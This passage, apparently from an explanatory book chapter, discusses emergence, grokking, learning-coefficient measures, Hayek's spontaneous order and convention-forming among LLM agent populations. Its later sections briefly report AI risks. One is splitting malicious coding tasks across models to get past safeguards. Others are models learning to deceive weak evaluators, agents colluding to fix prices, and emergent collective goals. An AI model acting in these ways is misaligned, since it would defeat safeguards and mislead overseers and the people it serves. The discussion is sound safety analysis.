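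The timing of a new ability is also partly random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All runs at the two largest sizes learned this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. The probability of the right token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

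Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later copy could. It therefore already had much of what the task required, but did not yet attend to the right parts of the text.

A simpler experiment suggests why that part comes suddenly. A one-layer transformer had to compute 16 outputs, each from three of 16 input bits. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network learned which three inputs determined one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. A large model's overall loss could fall smoothly even if the decline consisted of many such drops at different times.

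These results slightly strengthen the case for self-organization, because the starting values determine whether a network has an ability at all, even when the objective, data and design are the same in every run. In the two-weight network, the starting values determined only which weights produced the answer, which was always 2.

### More than a jump in scores

Krakauer and colleagues think this debate misuses the word "emergence". Emergence does not require a sudden jump. For example, engineers describe a fluid by its pressure and mass without tracking its molecules, and this description need not arise abruptly. A sudden jump is also not enough to show emergence. A program may fail until someone adds its last control loop and then suddenly work, but that does not make its success emergent.

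They list five signs of emergence and require at least some of them:

- adding parts produces a new internal organization
- a rapid change leads to a newly organized state
- the system uses compressed internal representations
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- abilities learned on one task carry over to different ones.

In each case, what matters is a simpler description of the system's inside that still predicts what it will do.

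They apply a stricter test for emergence to language models than to crystals. A crystal's properties arise from simple atoms following simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model extracts its structure from an enormous amount of human text, which they call "knowledge-in", and an ability that extensive training has in effect programmed would hardly count as emergent. Von Foerster's condition that a system draws order from its environment raises the same issue.

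One candidate is a transformer that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal model of the board. Krakauer and colleagues find this suggestive but incomplete, partly because a later study described the model as a large "bag of heuristics". Their standard suits the dispute over self-organization because it concerns what is inside the network. It is less useful for predicting whether a developer's next model will have a dangerous ability, because the danger does not depend on how compact the mechanism is.

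### How a network learned to add on a clock

Researchers have found the kind of simple internal description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, in one small network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

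It learned to turn each number into a rotation. In the simplest version, the number a becomes a turn of a/113 of a full circle. A turn of 100/113 followed by one of 50/113 ends at the same place as a turn of 37/113, so the circle does the wrapping round. The network represents each rotation by its sine and cosine and combines two rotations with the identities that students learn in trigonometry. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

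cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One term alone would be unreliable. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. When all five terms are added with equal weights, that answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, and when they removed the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before.

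Knowing the mechanism allowed them to measure its growth. They calculated the "restricted loss", the network's error when it uses only the five frequencies, and the "excluded loss", its error on the training examples without them. Training had three phases:

1. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the examples. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the five frequencies were not yet contributing.
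2. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the ordinary losses on training and test examples stayed flat. Meanwhile the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, as the network moved from memory to rotation.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the network shed what it had memorized, and only then did the test loss suddenly drop.

The rotation mechanism grew for about 8,000 passes before the jump. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper a year after using grokking as an example of a phase transition.

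Weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, drove the change. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, so it gradually replaced memorization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise finds that weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies in two-layer networks. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power's network grokked division without it, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking. Where it does apply, the developers chose a setting that favors small weights, and the network learned rotations that nobody had specified.

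### Measuring structure without knowing the mechanism

It took Nanda and colleagues a lot of manual work to understand one tiny network. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training, want a measure that works without such knowledge. Their main one is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how tightly the data pin down the weights. To define it, take all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks roughly as

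V ∝ ε^λ

For the one-weight network with loss (w − 2)², the region is the interval within √ε of 2, so λ is 1/2. If two weights each had their own target, the region would be a disc with area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. The two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 2)² has λ = 1/2, because the weights can move along the curve where their product is 2 without changing the loss. A low λ therefore means many changes to the weights don't change the loss.

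The theory behind λ also predicts sudden changes, at least for an idealized Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. After n examples, such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 20. The favored solution changes from the simple one to the complex one at about 14,400 examples. Gradient descent is a different process, so researchers have to check whether real networks behave similarly.

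In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run into five stages at the points where the λ curve levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it built an "induction circuit", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it there. They found no significant change in the last stage.

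The match between stages and abilities is good evidence that λ tracks real changes in the models, but Hoogland and colleagues studied only two small models in detail and did not show that changes in λ cause changes in structure. Existing theory also does not explain why λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Researchers have since applied λ and related methods to much larger networks, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

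### Which changes could anyone have predicted?

Jumps in exact-match scores are the easiest to predict. If small models' accuracy on single tokens climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, their score on ten-token answers stays low, but anyone tracking single-token accuracy can calculate what the score would be at 0.95. This method gives no warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

When training runs of the same size split into two groups, one with an ability and one without, developers can at best predict the odds that a run will have it. Estimating those odds requires many runs at each size, which is too expensive for the largest models, and a developer who trains a single large model sees only one outcome. Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest that the odds improve with size, so developers can more safely predict that a much larger model will have the ability than predict when it will appear.

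The warning signs inside networks are harder to use because researchers have mostly recognized them afterwards. Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network used, and they could not tell in advance when the jump would come. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed, but the researchers knew which heads to examine from the completed circuit. The local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

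## Spontaneous order among many AI systems, and the safety lessons drawn from self-organization

The term "self-organizing" fits a population of AI systems better than it fits a single network in training. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce a single loss that developers chose. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may trade or negotiate with one another on behalf of different people. Each agent has a goal from its developers or user and acts on what it can observe, but nobody sets a goal for the whole group. The term fits open markets and networks of agents best. It fits less well when a company runs fifty agents under one coordinator, because the company has planned much of the order in advance.

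### How prices share knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the classic account of unplanned order, Hayek (1945) argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small part of the knowledge the planner would need. Much of this knowledge is about temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality.

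In Hayek's main example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, and firms that use tin buy less of it without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people who don't use tin also change what they buy.

A higher price also determines who cuts back. Suppose a can maker would switch to another metal if tin cost $5 more per kilogram, while a solder maker would switch only after a rise of $20. If the price rises by $10, the can maker switches and the solder maker keeps buying. The remaining tin goes to the firm that would pay more for it, although nobody has compared the two firms' costs.

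Hayek thought that people "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order, though he did not think these adjustments were perfect. He believed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it. He later called this kind of social order spontaneous order. In 1988 he listed the term alongside cybernetics and self-organization as names for research on the same kind of problem. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) opens with that passage.

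Hayek had a similar theory of the mind. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described it as a system that classifies stimuli and forms itself as connections develop between nerve cells. *The Emergence of the Mind* (2011) argues that his ideas about spontaneous order informed this theory, while Oliva emphasizes how *The Sensory Order* drew on cybernetics, especially to explain purposeful behaviour.

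### Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

*Beyond the Sum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which it predicts will join markets as a new type of participant. It describes cities as products of spontaneous order and says that people in markets use local knowledge. It also lists differences between agents and people, such as agents' ability to respond in milliseconds and to use software to perfectly share what they have learned.

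*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads Hayek as saying that the nature of knowledge makes decentralization necessary. Much of that necessity would disappear if AI agents could pool everything they knew. But agents working for rival firms have good reasons to keep secrets. Hayek also held that only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them, and an agent cannot pass on a preference that its user has never expressed.

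*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defends spontaneous order more cautiously, against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's doubts that it deserves special status. It cites science and the market economy as examples of gradual, decentralized learning, and argues that such processes are necessary for widespread welfare but may not be sufficient.

More basically, AI agents may not behave enough like people for the comparison to hold. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that machine learning makes agents' goals opaque, so economists can know that an agent is optimizing something without knowing what. A tin buyer who wants to save money reacts predictably to a higher price, but an agent with an unknown goal might not, so researchers have to test how groups of agents behave.

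### An experiment on naming conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could form a convention that nobody had chosen for them. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Most populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model.

At each step, the experimenters paired two agents at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a "name" without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. Agents could see the results of their own last five games. Their instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a larger population or offer any reward for agreement across it.

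Pairs of agents rarely chose the same letter at first. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others. This was clearest in games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude, it did so in 26 of 40 runs, which is weaker evidence of bias because 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

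In Llama 3.1, the bias came from how agents responded to their past games. An agent almost always kept its letter after one match and switched after one mismatch. The difference between the letters appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had failed with M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This made M more common, which made further matches on M more likely.

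Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test AI systems in groups as well as individually. Their results support this, but the bias arises from the individual model's uneven response to failure. A tester who gave a single agent the right histories would find that response, but would have to know which histories to try. For example, after one game, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, the letter that eventually lost.

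The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by introducing committed agents that always used the other letter.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

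Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the convention Q without any outside push, whereas Llama 2 agents abandoned the convention M only when a majority of the group was committed to an alternative. In a similar experiment with people, a committed group of about 25% was enough. The Llama 3 figures are the least certain because they come from only three runs.

These conventions fit the definition of self-organization better than training does, because the agents' weights never changed and nobody rewarded the group for agreeing. The experimenters did choose how points were awarded and how agents were paired, much as von Foerster chose his magnets. They also chose a game in which every agent gains from agreement and no letter is better than another. Buyers and sellers have conflicting interests, so the results do not show that agents in a market would reach an order that suits everyone.

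*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites an earlier case in which interaction produced complex behaviour. In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and they learned to coordinate and use tools. OpenAI set the objectives by rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but nobody programmed the tactics and counter-tactics that the agents developed.

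### Risks that come from interaction

Agents can cause harm together even if each works as intended. Hammond and colleagues gave one GPT-3.5 model extra training on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

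Small errors can also accumulate as agents pass work to one another. In a second experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite would produce this drop, and an editor who checked only one rewrite could easily miss a loss that small.

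Feedback between agents can be much faster. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not start it. Hayek's argument depends on price changes reflecting changes in what people want or can supply. In a feedback loop, traders instead respond to price changes caused by other traders' responses.

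Collusion would distort prices too. Hammond and colleagues use the term for cooperation where people want competition, as in markets. Sellers' agents would form a harmful kind of spontaneous order if they learned to keep the price of tin high when there was no shortage, because buyers would then economize for no reason.

Other risks depend on interaction between models but don't involve self-organization. In one study, researchers divided malicious coding tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. Individual models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but the combination did so 43% of the time. A person controlled this system by planning the division of labour.

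The most speculative risk is that a group could acquire goals that none of its members has. For example, moderation bots that each try only to increase engagement might together push a social network's users towards particular political views. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of such collective agency among advanced AI agents. But they described groups of these agents as relatively rare, although some were already trading million-dollar assets. Such groups have since become much more common, so the lack of cases then is weak evidence about the risk now.

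### Lessons for building safer systems

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied ideas about complex systems to AI safety in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts. One of their lessons, that large safe systems often evolve from small safe ones, draws on a 1975 book by John Gall about why systems fail. Hendrycks develops the approach into a set of general lessons in his textbook.

One safety lesson is to test AI systems as well as theorize about them. Hendrycks compares this to drug trials, which companies need because nobody can predict from theory how a drug will affect every process in the body. The advice is sound, but it also applies to systems that do not self-organize, such as aircraft. Self-organization gives developers a further reason to test AI systems together, since neither driving model would have failed on a road where every other driver followed the same rule as that model.

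Hendrycks also warns that a safe system may become unsafe when developers scale it up, partly because new abilities can emerge. Engineers have long faced a similar problem. A column that doubles in every dimension weighs eight times as much, but its cross-section is only four times as large, so its own weight puts twice the stress on its base. Engineers can calculate this stress in advance, but developers often cannot calculate what a larger network will do.

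Hendrycks acknowledges that this warning limits the value of growing large systems from small safe ones. He still recommends this approach because operators get more chances to find flaws while a system is small enough to change easily. That is a good reason to gradually grow any system whose designers make mistakes, even one that does not organize itself.

Subgoals can also displace the original goal. In Hendrycks's example, a politician who wants to improve residents' lives concentrates on creating jobs, then approves a factory that pollutes the area. One politician can make this mistake alone, so the example does not depend on self-organization. Delegation among AI agents is a better example, because a goal could change slightly each time one agent passes it to another, as the facts did in the rewritten articles.

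Steinhardt's 2023 proposals include sharp penalties for bad behaviour. He compares weak penalties to low doses of antibiotics, which leave some bacteria alive to evolve resistance. A model first trained with evaluators who are easy to fool could learn to deceive them, then get better at deception as the evaluators improve. If the evaluators were strict from the start, small steps towards deception would earn no reward. This argument treats training as optimization, in which a model moves step by step towards whatever earns a reward, and it does not depend on self-organization. One reader objected that no evaluator could stay strict enough once a model was far more capable than its overseers.

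Steinhardt also suggested training models to stop pursuing various goals after a certain point, hoping they would learn to limit their aims in general. He considered this idea uncommon in traditional engineering, although a thermostat stops the heating when a room is warm enough. Getting models to apply the habit to goals that did not come up in training is harder, and the comparison with other complex systems does not explain how to do it.

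### Are complex systems really hard to control?

Another objection to these lessons is that "complex systems are hard to control" is circular, because people partly define complexity by how hard a system is to understand. Steinhardt can answer this, since he defined complex adaptive systems by their interacting, adapting parts and then argued that such systems are hard to control. The objection applies more strongly to Hendrycks. If a complex system is by definition one that nobody can understand by studying its parts one at a time, the claim that theory alone cannot make it safe adds little to the definition.

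Critics can also object that many of the standard examples describe a single failed attempt at control, whereas people can often learn from failure and try again. Introducing cane toads to protect Australia's sugar crop was a disaster, but some of Hendrycks's own examples are more encouraging. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, yet by one estimate the drugs still saved about 200,000 lives a year in the United States in the early 2000s. People can also predict the direction of a change even when they can't predict its details. For example, they can predict that demand for tin will fall when its price rises.

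Steinhardt conceded in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals, two of the worst problems in other complex systems, were not yet common in deep networks, but he expected them to arise later. His argument for preparing for them relied mainly on analogy at the time.

Interaction matters most to Steinhardt's proposal for more diverse models. If one model acquired harmful goals, others might act to stop it, but only if they did not share those goals. Diversity would also make it less likely that many agents had the same flaw. But Steinhardt warned that diverse goals could make results worse for the whole population, because competition might favour harmful behaviour. The driving experiment illustrates another drawback, since models with different rules clashed far more often than models without specialized training.

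Engineers use varied backup systems because they are less likely to fail together. But unlike AI systems, which may compete or need to agree on shared conventions, backup systems do neither. Developers therefore cannot judge how much diversity is safe without studying how different models interact. Ashery and colleagues did not test this, because each of their populations contained only one model.
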